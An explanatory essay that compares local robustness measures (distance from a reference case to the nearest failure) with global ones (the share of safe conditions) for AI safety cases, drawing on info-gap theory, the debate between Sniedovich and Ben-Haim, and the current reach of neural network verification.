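# Should AI safety evaluations measure robustness around a reference case or across the whole space?

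## Two ways to measure robustness, and what a safety case is

Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working acceptably when its circumstances change. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the change may be a noisy camera image, an unusual request, or a web page where someone has planted misleading instructions. Developers and regulators want to know how robust a system is before people depend on it, and they would like a number so they can compare systems.

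An evaluator can measure robustness by starting from one typical situation and finding how far conditions must drift before the system first fails. This is a local measure. A global measure instead samples situations from the whole range the system may meet and finds the fraction in which it stays safe. The two measures can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Which one to use depends on what someone intends to claim with the result, and in AI safety such a claim belongs in a document called a safety case.

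### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where developers once assured safety by following product design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, since the rules gave developers little reason to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively. Safety cases emerged as the alternative and have since spread to defence, aerospace and autonomous vehicles.

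The developer typically writes the safety case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to whoever decides, for instance the board or a regulator. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to use the case to show otherwise.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Objectives state what "safe enough" means. In their sketch of a case for a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most advanced existing systems), the objective is that the probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. Arguments are claims that together imply the objective, such as that the model is not capable enough to do serious harm even if it tried. Evidence is whatever supports those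 claims, such as evaluation results, reports from outside testers and forecasts of later improvements. Scope states the conditions under which the argument holds. The sketch assumes that anyone with a free online account can use the model, and it leaves a margin for further gains in capability. Once those gains use up the margin, the developer must prepare a new case.

Critics object that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because adequate ones are hard to write and review. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but there is little empirical evidence that they work. The link between a safety case's evidence and its claims therefore needs close attention. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), a working group of engineers and researchers from the aviation, rail and car industries, warn in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that the usual machine learning score, average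 performance over a dataset, is not enough to decide whether a system that relies on machine learning is safe. A robustness figure can fill part of that gap, but it covers only the model. Zhao (2025) stresses in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups and human oversight.

### Conditions, failures and a reference case

Both measures require the evaluator to define a condition space, the set of all deployment conditions that the evaluation considers. The evaluator describes this space with chosen variables. In its standard on formal methods for neural networks, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) defines a similar concept, a "domain", as the possible inputs to a network, characterised by attributes of the environment. For a program that processes text, one attribute can be the maximum sentence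 length. For a program that detects faces, the attributes may include a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels and how much of the face must be visible.

Suppose an AI assistant answers questions and reads documents for its user. Two variables describe its deployment: the length of the conversation and the amount of untrusted text in it. Untrusted text is text from web pages, emails or files that an outsider may have written to manipulate the assistant. Each variable runs from 0 to 10, so the condition space is a square. Each point in the square represents many actual conversations, so the evaluator needs a rule for when the assistant counts as failing at a point. For example, it could count as failing if it breaks the safety requirement in at least one of a fixed number of trials.

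Neither the distance nor the share reflects conditions left out of the space, so it also matters where the space's boundaries are drawn. In a draft standard on statistical methods, ISO (2025) distinguishes robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. Its example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Tests with background noise or borrowed English words measure robustness inside that domain, while tests with Austrian German measure robustness outside it.

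The failure set is the part of the condition space in which the system breaks the stated safety requirement, so it depends on how that requirement is worded. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three tests that researchers apply to a classifier after making a small change to an input such as a photograph. They can require the classifier to label the altered photograph correctly, to give it the original's true label, or only to give the same answer as before. A classifier that gives the same wrong answer for the original and every variation passes the third test, which is the weakest. That stability is no use in a safety case, which has to derive its failure set from the safety requirement itself.

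The reference case, or nominal scenario, is the developer's best estimate of what ordinary use will look like in deployment. For the assistant, we set it at (2, 2), which represents fairly short conversations with little untrusted text.

Suppose the developer has two candidates. Assistant A fails whenever conversation length exceeds 6, regardless of the amount of untrusted text. Assistant B fails only when conversation length is between 3 and 4 and the amount of untrusted text is between 1 and 3.

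### Distance to failure

Distance to failure is the largest radius around the reference case that contains no failure. Write F for the failure set, c₀ for the reference case, and d(c₀, c) for the distance between the reference case and some other condition c. Then the distance to failure is

r = inf { d(c₀, c) : c ∈ F }.

Here "inf", the infimum, is the largest number that is not greater than any of the listed distances. It equals the minimum when there is a nearest failure. Assistant A has no nearest failure, because it works at a length of exactly 6 and fails at any length above that. Every condition closer to the reference case than r is safe. If the system fails at the reference case itself, r is zero.

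Assistant A's nearest failures lie straight along the length axis, just past 6, so r = 6 − 2 = 4. Assistant B's nearest failure is the point (3, 2), so r = 3 − 2 = 1. By this measure, A is four times as robust as B.

Several fields have their own name for this quantity. In machine learning, *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) calls it the "maximum safe radius", the distance from an original image to the closest altered image that changes the classifier's answer. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) calls it "pointwise robustness", which it credits to Bastani and colleagues. In mathematical optimisation, *A unified approach to inverse robust optimization problems* (2021) describes a "resilience ball", the largest ball around a fixed scenario within which a solution keeps to its budget.

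Delseny and colleagues point out that the analyst has to choose the distance metric d, and that a good one is very hard to design when inputs have many dimensions. The assistants are an easy case because each one's nearest failures differ from the reference case only in length, and the common distance formulas all give the same distance for such pairs.

### Safe share

Safe share is the probability of a safe outcome when the evaluator draws conditions at random under a stated rule. That rule is the sampling distribution, D, and it decides how often each condition comes up for testing. In symbols, the safe share is

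S = P(c ∉ F), with c drawn from D,

or one minus the probability of landing in the failure set. Under uniform sampling every part of the square is equally likely, and S is just the safe area divided by the total area of 100. Assistant A is safe on a strip 6 wide and 10 high, which gives 60%. Assistant B fails in a rectangle measuring 1 by 2 and is safe everywhere else, which gives 98%.

Planners outside AI score their options similarly. *Strategic Positioning in Tactical Scenario Planning* (2009) estimates a plan's robustness as the percentage of scenarios in which it reaches its target, weighting each scenario by its probability. In forestry, *Decision support for sustainable forest harvest planning using multi-scenario multiobjective robust optimization* (2024) tests 109 candidate solutions in 1,000 generated scenarios. The decision-maker sets a minimum threshold for each of 36 objectives,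 and a candidate's robustness is the percentage of scenarios in which it meets them.

A safe share means little without its sampling distribution, D. Changing D will generally change Assistant B's safe share of 98%, but the assistant's distance to failure stays at 1. Uniform sampling is convenient but can be a poor choice. Li and colleagues reject it for images because a uniform draw from all possible inputs does not correspond to meaningful pictures, and the failures it finds may also be meaningless. An evaluator can instead use an operational profile, a sampling distribution meant to match how often conditions occur in real use.

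Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, observe that people who reason about systems with formal proofs often treat every input as possible, or rule some out with explicit constraints. People who come from machine learning usually assume a distribution, which they infer from training data or take from the user. Distance to failure suits the formal-proof approach because it requires only a set of possible conditions and a way to measure the distance between them, whereas safe share requires a distribution.

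### Three meanings of "global robustness"

Safe share is a global measure, but the word "global" can be confusing in the machine-learning literature. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* finds no agreed definition of global robustness, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that research communities are not always consistent even in their use of "robustness". Three meanings of "global" are common.

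Some researchers use "robustness" to mean a share of conditions. Li and colleagues draw inputs at random from a distribution and estimate the probability that an input has a failure somewhere in its neighbourhood. Zhao describes "total statistical robustness", the probability that a model's answer stays the same when a randomly drawn input is altered at random. Both measures differ slightly from the safe share because they depend on what small changes do around each input, while the safe share depends on whether the system meets its safety requirement at the condition drawn.

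By robustness, others mean a property that must hold at every input. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a network as globally robust if any two inputs within a distance ε of each other, anywhere in the input space, produce outputs that differ by at most δ. Its example is adaptive cruise control, where similar surroundings should not lead to drastically different control actions. One pair that violates the property refutes it, so there is no percentage to report. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) adopted a similar definition.

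A classifier that must always pick a label cannot meet a strict version of global robustness unless it gives the same answer everywhere. The survey relays an argument from Leino and colleagues that any other classifier has some input arbitrarily close to the boundary between two answers. Their solution is to let the classifier decline to answer near the boundary. Even where global robustness is possible, proving it takes a lot of computation. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) presents a method that handles networks 500 artificial neurons wide, up from a previous best of 15, but these networks are still far smaller than a language model.

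A third group uses "global robustness" to mean an average of local results over a dataset. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) takes the largest safe radius around each test input and defines global robustness as the expected value of those radii. *GREAT Score* (2023) instead uses a generative model, so that the evaluation covers the whole data distribution and not only a fixed test set. An average radius is a distance, not a percentage, and it can hide bad cases. For example, safe radii of 0.1 and 7.9 have the same average as two radii of 4.

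From here on, "global robustness" means a share of conditions, and the safe share is its measure.

### Opposite rankings

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails when | length exceeds 6 | length is 3 to 4 and untrusted text is 1 to 3 |
| Distance to failure from (2, 2) | 4 | 1 |
| Safe share under uniform sampling | 60% | 98% |

Assistant A is more robust by distance because its failures, though common across the square, are far from ordinary use. Assistant B is more robust by share because its failures are rare across the square, but a conversation one unit longer than the developer expected is enough to reach them. Both calculations are correct. The same kind of disagreement can arise for networks in general. *Structural Robustness and Vulnerability of Networks* (2024) lists the probability of reaching a performance goal and the smallest disturbance that causes a given loss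 as two possible measures of robustness, and cautions that worst-case and expected-case measures can differ substantially.

*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) lists six robustness quantities from machine learning and reports that researchers have never agreed on which one truly represents robustness. An evaluator therefore can't choose between measures by looking up the accepted one.

The fiercest debate over the local measure concerned info-gap, a decision theory that Yakov Ben-Haim developed for choices under severe uncertainty. Under info-gap, the preferred option is the one that tolerates the largest error in a best estimate. *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (2011), which applies the theory to environmental clean-up, defines robustness as the maximum horizon of uncertainty at which failure cannot occur. Info-gap would select Assistant A,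 but its critics would object that a wide safe zone around a poor estimate gives little assurance of safety.

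## Measuring the distance from a reference case to failure

Once the evaluator has set a reference case, measuring the distance to failure takes four steps:

1. Fix the failure threshold, the rule that separates an acceptable result from a failure.
2. Choose the distance, the formula for how far any condition lies from the reference case.
3. Grow nested sets around the reference case. Each set holds every condition up to some distance away, so it also contains all the smaller sets.
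4. Stop at the first failure.

If the distance between two conditions is the larger of their differences in conversation length and in untrusted text, the nested sets are squares centred on the reference case. For Assistant A, the largest square without a failure extends 4 units from the reference case in each direction.

The measured distance depends on the threshold for failure. Suppose a point counts as a failure when the assistant breaks the safety requirement at least once in 100 trials. If the evaluator runs 1,000 trials at each point instead, rarer failures will show up, and A's boundary might move from a length of 6 to 5. The distance would then drop from 4 to 3 even though the assistant hasn't changed.

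### The info-gap robustness function

Info-gap puts the same steps into a formula. In slightly simplified notation, Ben-Haim (2000), in *Robust Rationality and Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty*, defines the robustness of an option q as

α̂(q, k) = max { α : min R(q, v) ≥ k, with v ranging over C(α, ṽ) }.

Here v is the set of quantities the analyst is unsure of, and ṽ is the best estimate of them. C(α, ṽ) is the set of values that lie within α of the estimate, where α is the "horizon of uncertainty". R(q, v) is the reward from option q if the true values are v, and k is the smallest acceptable reward. The robustness of q is the largest α at which its worst reward across C(α, ṽ) is still at least k. An option that falls short of k even at the best estimate has a robustness of zero.

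When measuring distance to failure, v is the deployment condition, ṽ is the reference case and R is a safety score. The horizon of uncertainty has no upper limit, so the analyst does not have to say in advance how far the deployment condition could be from the reference case.

Ben-Haim proves that a stricter requirement always lowers the robustness, provided that the reward varies continuously with the uncertain quantities. A graph of robustness against k, called the robustness curve, therefore slopes downwards. Where it is steep, lowering k slightly adds a lot of tolerance for error. Ben-Haim considers it an advantage that the decision-maker can look at the curve before settling on k. In a safety case, however, a developer could be tempted to relax the threshold until the distance looked comfortable. It would be better to fix the threshold first and show the curve next to it.

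### A worked example: saving the Sumatran rhino

*Robust Decision-Making under Severe Uncertainty for Conservation Management* (Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2005) applied info-gap to the Sumatran rhino, which by the mid-1980s survived only in a few small populations. A 1987 analysis had found that captive breeding offered the highest expected benefit. Conservationists tried it, but numbers did not grow, and capturing wild animals seriously harmed some populations. Regan and colleagues asked how wrong the estimates behind such a choice could be before another option became better.

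They simplified the problem and chose numbers for illustration. The population faces one of four threats: poaching (probability 0.1), loss of habitat (0.3), demographic accidents such as a chance run of deaths (0.5), or disease (0.1). Each option has a utility against each threat, defined as the probability that the population survives for 30 years. For captive breeding the utilities are 0.9, 0.2, 0.01 and 0.4, in the same order. Its expected utility is

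0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.195.

A new reserve comes to 0.14, and moving the animals elsewhere (translocation) comes to 0.095.

The analysis then lets every probability and every utility differ from its estimate by up to a fraction α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. In the worst case, every utility falls by that fraction, and probability shifts towards demographic accidents, the threat that each of the three options handles worst. The worst-case expected utility is (1 − α)(0.195 − 0.185α) for captive breeding and (1 − α)(0.14 − 0.05α) for a new reserve.

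| Error allowed (α) | Captive breeding | New reserve | Translocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.195 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| 0.2 | 0.126 | 0.104 | 0.069 |
| 0.4 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 0.046 |
| 0.6 | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.027 |

Captive breeding starts highest and falls fastest, because it is almost useless against the most likely threat. It drops below the new reserve at an α of about 0.41, where both options guarantee about 0.071. Captive breeding is the better choice if the requirement is above that level, and the reserve is better if it is below. Captive breeding can meet a requirement of 0.12 with errors of up to about 22%, compared with about 11% for the reserve. No option can meet a requirement of 0.2, even if every estimate is right.

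These figures follow from the published table and definitions, but they differ from those Regan and colleagues report. They put the crossing at about 0.15 on their graph. They also give the reserve a robustness of about 0.34 at a requirement of 0.07, whereas the table implies about 0.41 for both the reserve and captive breeding. The ranking reverses either way, but on the recalculated figures the reserve is the better choice only for someone who would accept roughly a 7% chance of survival. Reviewers of a safety case should recompute any robustness curve from its inputs.

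### What searches and proofs can show

The rhino problem has a simple formula for the worst case. AI systems rarely do, so evaluators have to find upper and lower bounds on the distance to failure.

A search that finds a failure gives an upper bound on the distance to failure. If the evaluator finds a failure 2 units from the reference case, the distance is at most 2, but it may be less, since the search may have missed a closer failure. Suppose someone tests Assistant B only at even-numbered conditions, such as (2, 4) and (4, 2). The only failure on that grid is (4, 2), at a distance of 2, but B's true distance is 1. Stopping at the first failure gives the right distance only if the search missed no closer ones. A search can also find no failures even when some exist.

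A formal proof gives a lower bound on the distance to failure. A program called a verifier tries to prove that no input in a region breaks the requirement. If it succeeds for all inputs within 0.5 of the reference case, the distance is at least 0.5. The true distance may be much larger, because many verifiers overestimate the range of outputs a network can produce.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each lie between −1 and 1. A network computes their sum and their difference, then adds the two results. The x₂ terms cancel and leave 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The verification method that needs the least computation tracks only the range of each intermediate number, so it misses the cancellation and gives a range of −4 to 4. If the safety limit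 were 3, this method could not confirm that the network is safe, although it is.

A method of this kind is "incomplete", meaning it returns either "verified" or "unknown". A "complete" verifier splits the region into smaller pieces until it reaches a definite answer or runs out of time. The verification problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero. In practice, a complete verifier's running time can grow exponentially with problem size.

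For Assistant B, the search and the proof together place the distance between 0.5 and 2. The gap shows how much the evaluator still doesn't know about the system. It comes from both the failures that the search missed and the verifier's conservative estimates, so a better search or a tighter proof would narrow it. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply both methods to the simpler networks that researchers substitute for parts of a language model to make it easier to interpret. For each layer of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, they plot the largest mismatch between the substitute and the original that an attack could find and the largest that a verifier could not rule out. Both figures rise in the later layers. If only the verifier's figure had risen, its conservative estimates might have been the cause, but the attacks show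 that the mismatch does grow.

*Post-Solve Robustness in Decision Engines* (Hu, 2026) proposes that industrial planning software should report a certified radius, the smallest change found that breaks the plan, and an estimated risk of failure. The first two are lower and upper bounds on the distance to failure, and a safety case should also give both where it can. Only the lower bound supports a claim that the system has no failures within a given distance.

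### How far proofs reach in 2026

Much of the evidence on verifiers comes from an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets. In a typical task, the tool receives a network, an image and a radius, and must determine whether any change to the image within that radius alters the network's answer.

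The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving that the property held in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Most of these networks are small, and the changes are often tiny. The competition's image classifiers based on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. Their tasks let each colour value in the image change by 1/255, a single step on the usual scale. A much larger image classifier, with 138 million parameters, appears in 18 tasks, some of which alter only one pixel. For text, two classifiers of about 4,000 parameters classify sentences that a language model has converted into lists of numbers,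 so a proof about the classifier does not cover the language model.

Even networks trained with verification in mind can be hard to verify. One of them correctly labels 83.54% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stays correct within a radius of 2/255 for only 66.04%, and it reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 6.58%. Verifiers' results are also sometimes wrong. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the tool that came fourth, and one for the winner. A safety case that relies on a verifier should therefore explain how someone checked the verifier's output.

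Proofs about language models are less advanced. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage", with frequent false alarms. Their method looks for the largest radius it can prove. They tested it on ten small models that classify text as positive or negative.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests models up to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The method tries to certify that small changes will not alter the model's next token (a word or part of a word). At a radius of 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 samples. A less cautious setting certified 54%, but under that setting an attack changed the model's prediction in two certified cases at smaller radii. The stricter setting removed those errors, but raising a safety margin until attacks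 stop working provides weaker evidence than a proof.

A certificate for one token also guarantees little about a whole answer. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which deals with tampering in training data, points out that such a certificate holds only if all the earlier tokens stay the same. The certificate also counts any different token as harmful, even though the new wording may be just as good.

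Some researchers prove narrower claims instead. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a three-connection circuit for closing quotation marks in a modified model of GPT-2's size. The proof covers a declared list of 1,280 prompts. Ladner and Althoff check one layer at a time because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cut peak memory use by 34% to 39% on some networks by splitting the stored parameters between two processors. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

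For now, a developer of a frontier model can search for failures and report an upper bound on the distance from the reference case to the nearest one. Leaving aside certificates based on random noise, which are statistical, none of these methods gives a lower bound on that distance for the behaviour of the whole model.

### How units decide the answer

A third assistant, C, fails whenever untrusted text exceeds 5, regardless of conversation length. Its distance from (2, 2) is 5 − 2 = 3, so Assistant A, whose distance is 4, looks more robust. But the scale for untrusted text is arbitrary. If the evaluator counts each unit of text as two, C's distance becomes 6 while A's stays at 4, so C looks more robust even though neither assistant has changed.

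The evaluator's choice of units determines how much extra text counts as the same departure from ordinary use as one extra unit of length. C beats A whenever a unit of text counts for more than 4/3 units of length. A safety case should report this threshold, since a reviewer may find it easier to judge whether the weight should be above or below 4/3 than to defend an exact value.

The rhino study depends on the same kind of choice. It measures errors as fractions of each estimate, so at an α of 0.4 captive breeding's utility of 0.9 can fall by 0.36, but its utility of 0.01 can fall by only 0.004. If every probability and utility could instead be wrong by the same absolute amount, the reversal that the study was meant to illustrate would disappear. At an error of 0.05, captive breeding's worst-case expected utility would be about 0.113, against 0.077 for the new reserve, and captive breeding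 would stay ahead until both options reached zero at an error of 0.2.

The evaluator must also decide how to combine differences in several variables into one distance. Izza and Marques-Silva list four common formulas. The condition (5, 6), for example, differs from the reference case by 3 in length and 4 in text. Its distance is 2 if we count the variables that changed, 7 if we add the differences, 5 if we measure in a straight line, and 4 if we take the largest difference.

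No formula determines which of these is right. Hu leaves the choice to whoever owns the application, since they know which changes matter. Physical units help where they exist. For example, one set of tasks in the 2026 competition moves a robot's camera by a hundredth of a millimetre, which is easy to recognise as small. Dividing each variable by the amount it typically varies in real use makes the units comparable, but it requires data on real use, which measuring a distance was meant to avoid.

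### Distances for language models

The simplest way to measure the distance between two prompts is to count the edits, in characters, words or tokens, needed to turn one into the other. This count is easy to compute and leaves little room for dispute, but it ignores meaning. Adding "not" can reverse an instruction with a single edit, while a faithful paraphrase may change almost every word.

Distances based on meaning are intended to fix this. They usually rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words so that similar words lie close together. Liu and colleagues let the embedding of each chosen word move a limited distance. Ladner and Althoff start from each word's synonyms and fill in the space between them. Either way, the region includes points that match no real word, so verification may fail because of an input that nobody could type. The distance is also only as good as the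 embedding or the list of synonyms. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, researchers do not yet have an adequate mathematical model of tokens and changes in meaning.

Small changes in meaning can still have large effects. Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, and GPT-2 changed its prediction for the next token in 21% of cases. A different next token is not necessarily unsafe, though, so this result doesn't measure the distance to failure needed for a safety case.

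A third option is to count how many deployment conditions differ from the reference case. For example, the user might write in another language, or the assistant might gain access to email. This distance suits a safety case because reviewers can understand it and evaluators can test it exhaustively at small distances. With ten on-or-off conditions, there are 10 ways to change one and 45 ways to change two. If the system passes at the reference case and at all 55 of these combinations, the distance to failure is at least 3 under the chosen pass rule. This gives a lower bound without using a verifier, although it rests on a limited number of trials at each combination. The count ignores how often each change happens and how large it is, so a new language and access to email count equally.

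None of these distances measures how hard it is for a determined person to make the system fail. For deliberate misuse, the evaluator can measure an attacker's effort as the hours skilled testers need to cause a first failure. The result is an upper bound for attackers with the same skills and tools, since someone else may be faster. It leaves out failures that ordinary users meet by accident, and it can go out of date quickly. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* counts more than 400 papers on attacks against language models from 2023 to 2025, and just over half as many on defences. Once someone publishes a working method, the next attacker may need minutes instead of days. The evaluator should therefore report the hours with a date and a description of the testers and the help they had.

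## The dispute over info-gap and distances measured from a poor estimate

Info-gap is meant for cases where nobody can say how wrong the best estimate may be, yet it measures robustness as a distance from that estimate. Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, considers this a fatal flaw. At the end of 2006 he launched a campaign against the theory in Australia, where many ecologists had adopted it. His *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* lists 82 questions about what he calls a "voodoo decision theory". Ben-Haim has answered some of the criticisms, but neither man has persuaded the other. In January 2022 Sniedovich was still objecting, in *Review 2-2022*, to a chapter Ben-Haim had published in a 2019 book on deep uncertainty, which is uncertainty where the parties cannot agree on probabilities or models.

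Several of the objections to info-gap apply to any distance measured from a reference case, so they matter to someone evaluating an AI system. The dispute is also partly about whether info-gap deserves its reputation, which matters little for that purpose.

### Radius of stability and maximin

One objection is that info-gap robustness is not new. Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, equates it with the radius of stability, the size of the smallest disturbance that can make a stable system unstable. He found the phrase in a 1957 paper about stars. A 1962 paper uses it for the radius of the largest circle within which a formula remains stable. Control engineers later used the same idea to measure how much model error a design can tolerate. The maximum safe radius in machine learning is the same kind of measure.

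Sniedovich accepts that people in many fields have properly used the radius of stability for decades to study small disturbances around a known value. But he objects to Ben-Haim applying it to a value nobody trusts.

He also proves that info-gap is a case of the maximin rule, which the mathematician Abraham Wald introduced in 1939 as a way to make decisions without probabilities. The rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sniedovich treats robustness as a game. The decision-maker picks an option and a radius, and then an opponent, who stands for nature, picks any condition within that radius. The decision-maker scores the radius if the option meets its requirement under that condition, and zero if it doesn't. With Assistant A, a radius of 4 guarantees a score of 4, because A works everywhere within it. A radius of 5 lets the opponent choose a conversation of length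 6.5, where A fails and the score is zero. The best guaranteed score is therefore 4, which is A's distance to failure.

Ben-Haim (2010) replies that info-gap and maximin cannot be the same rule because they sometimes lead to different choices. Figures from the rhino study can illustrate his argument. Suppose the conservationists believe their estimates could be wrong by up to 60%. In the worst case, captive breeding then has an expected utility of 0.034 and a new reserve has 0.044, so under maximin they should choose the reserve. But suppose they also need an expected utility of at least 0.12. Neither option can guarantee that with errors of 60%. Captive breeding can guarantee it with errors of up to 22%, compared with 11% for the reserve, so under info-gap they should choose captive breeding. If they had no idea how large the errors could be, they could not apply this form of maximin.

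Ben-Haim concedes that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as a maximin choice by assuming a suitable limit on the error, which in this example would be 22%. But he objects that real decision-makers cannot change what they believe about the error just to make the worst case acceptable. Sniedovich answers that the comparison relies on a needlessly narrow version of maximin, with a radius fixed in advance. In his proof, the decision-maker chooses the radius.

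Both men are right because they are comparing different things. The info-gap formula is a maximin problem with an unusual score, but a person who maximises the worst reward within a fixed radius may still choose differently from a person who starts with a required reward.

*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (Troffaes and Gosling, 2011) works out when info-gap analysis and minimising the worst expected cost lead to the same choice. In its example, inspectors must decide how many animals to test in an imported herd of 250, knowing almost nothing about the probability that an animal is diseased. If the expected cost must not exceed 3 million units, the info-gap choice is to test 10 animals, which keeps the expected cost within the limit for any probability up to about 0.0015. Minimising the worst expected cost over the same range of probabilities also gives 10.

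They prove that the choices agree under two conditions. The required level must equal the best worst-case result available at the given radius, and that result must get worse as soon as the radius grows. Pass-or-fail requirements can break the second condition. Within 3 units of the reference case, neither Assistant A nor Assistant C fails, so a maximin comparison of passes and failures at that radius is a tie. Their distances are 4 and 3, so A wins under info-gap. Troffaes and Gosling think any reasonable person would probably agree with info-gap in such a case. They also give an example where info-gap produces the tie, even though one option has the smaller worst-case loss at every radius. The tie occurs because both options' worst-case losses jump past the limit at the same radius.

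Info-gap's link to older theory is harmless and even useful for an AI evaluator. Ben-Haim agrees that an algorithm for finding maximin solutions can, in many cases, also calculate info-gap robustness.

### When the estimate is a guess

A more serious objection is that the estimate may be little better than a guess, since Ben-Haim recommends info-gap for cases where the best models and data are highly uncertain. Sniedovich compares the method to a treasure hunt across Australia. The hunters' poor estimate puts the treasure in central Melbourne, so they search around there, although the treasure could just as well be in the Simpson Desert or north of Brisbane.

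He argues that if the estimate is a wild guess, there is no reason to examine its neighbourhood rather than any other, and if the true value probably lies nearby, the uncertainty is not severe. *Fooled by Local Robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012) lists three features that together make a radius of stability unsuitable: a vast space of possibilities, a poor estimate, and no information about likelihoods.

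Ben-Haim (2012) replied in the same issue of *Risk Analysis* with *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*. He argues that an info-gap analyst finds out how wrong the estimate can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable, without assuming that the estimate is right. The analyst should be confident only near the estimate if even a small error could cause a failure, but confidence is justified over a wide range if the outcome stays acceptable despite enormous errors. The analyst has to judge how much tolerance for error is enough.

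Sniedovich rejects this description of the method. Nobody knows the true value, so nobody can say how wrong the estimate is. The calculation gives only the size of the safe region around a chosen point, and an analyst could run it around any other point.

Ben-Haim is right that the result does not depend on a correct estimate. The calculation shows that Assistant A is safe in all conditions within 4 units of (2, 2), and this remains true even if (2, 2) turns out to be a terrible forecast. But a claim that A will be safe in deployment also assumes that real conversations will stay within those 4 units, and the calculation provides no evidence for that. A larger distance makes the assumption easier to defend but does not remove the need for evidence.

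Rankings have the same weakness. Suppose typical conversations turn out to be at (8, 2), far longer than the developer expected. Assistant A tolerates four times as much error as B, but A fails at (8, 2) and B works. Ben-Haim has proved that, under particular conditions, a change that raises robustness never lowers the probability of success. An analyst who relied on this proof would have to show that those conditions hold.

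### Conditions beyond the first failure

Once the expanding sets reach a failure, nothing further away can affect the score. Sniedovich calls the rest of the space "No Man's Land". For example, a version of Assistant A that failed only when conversation length was between 6 and 7 and untrusted text was between 1 and 3 would be safe in 98% of the square, while A is safe in only 60%. Both would still have a distance to failure of 4.

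The size of the space doesn't affect the distance to failure either. Suppose the developer discovers that conversations can be ten times as long as planned, so length runs from 0 to 100. Assistant A still fails above 6. Its safe share under uniform sampling drops from 60% to 6%, but its distance to failure is still 4. Sniedovich finds it absurd that a measure meant for severe uncertainty stays the same when the uncertainty grows.

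Ben-Haim answers that info-gap's nested sets usually expand without limit, except where a physical or logical bound applies, such as the rule that a probability cannot exceed 1. He therefore denies that the analysis is local. He also argues that an unbounded family of sets has no worst case, since a larger set always contains something more extreme.

This does not answer the objection, because the calculation stops at the first failure even though the sets may grow without limit. How Assistant A behaves in conversations of length 20 or 90 has no effect on the result. As for the worst case, Sniedovich points out that a requirement can only pass or fail, so once the analyst has found a failure, nothing further out can be worse.

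The fixed score has an advantage that Sniedovich does not credit. A developer can raise a safe share by adding easy conditions to the space, but this does not improve the distance to failure. If length also runs to 100 for Assistant B, its safe share rises from 98% to 99.8%, although B is no safer than before.

### How much of the space a distance covers

Sniedovich usually assumes that the safe region around the estimate is tiny compared with the whole space. He treats this as the textbook case because Ben-Haim describes most common info-gap models as unbounded, and any finite region is a negligible part of an unbounded space. An AI evaluator who has set limits on the condition space can calculate how much of it the region covers. The region within 4 units of (2, 2) covers lengths and amounts of text from 0 to 6, or 36% of the square. For Assistant B, the region within 1 unit covers 4%.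 B's distance to failure gives no information about the other 96%, nearly all of which is safe.

With more variables, the covered part can shrink dramatically. Suppose the reference case is in the middle of the space and every variable has the same range. The evaluator measures distance in a straight line, and the first failure is so far away that the safe region, a ball, touches every side of the space. For an even number of variables n, the ball fills

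π^(n/2) / (2^n × (n/2)!)

of the space.

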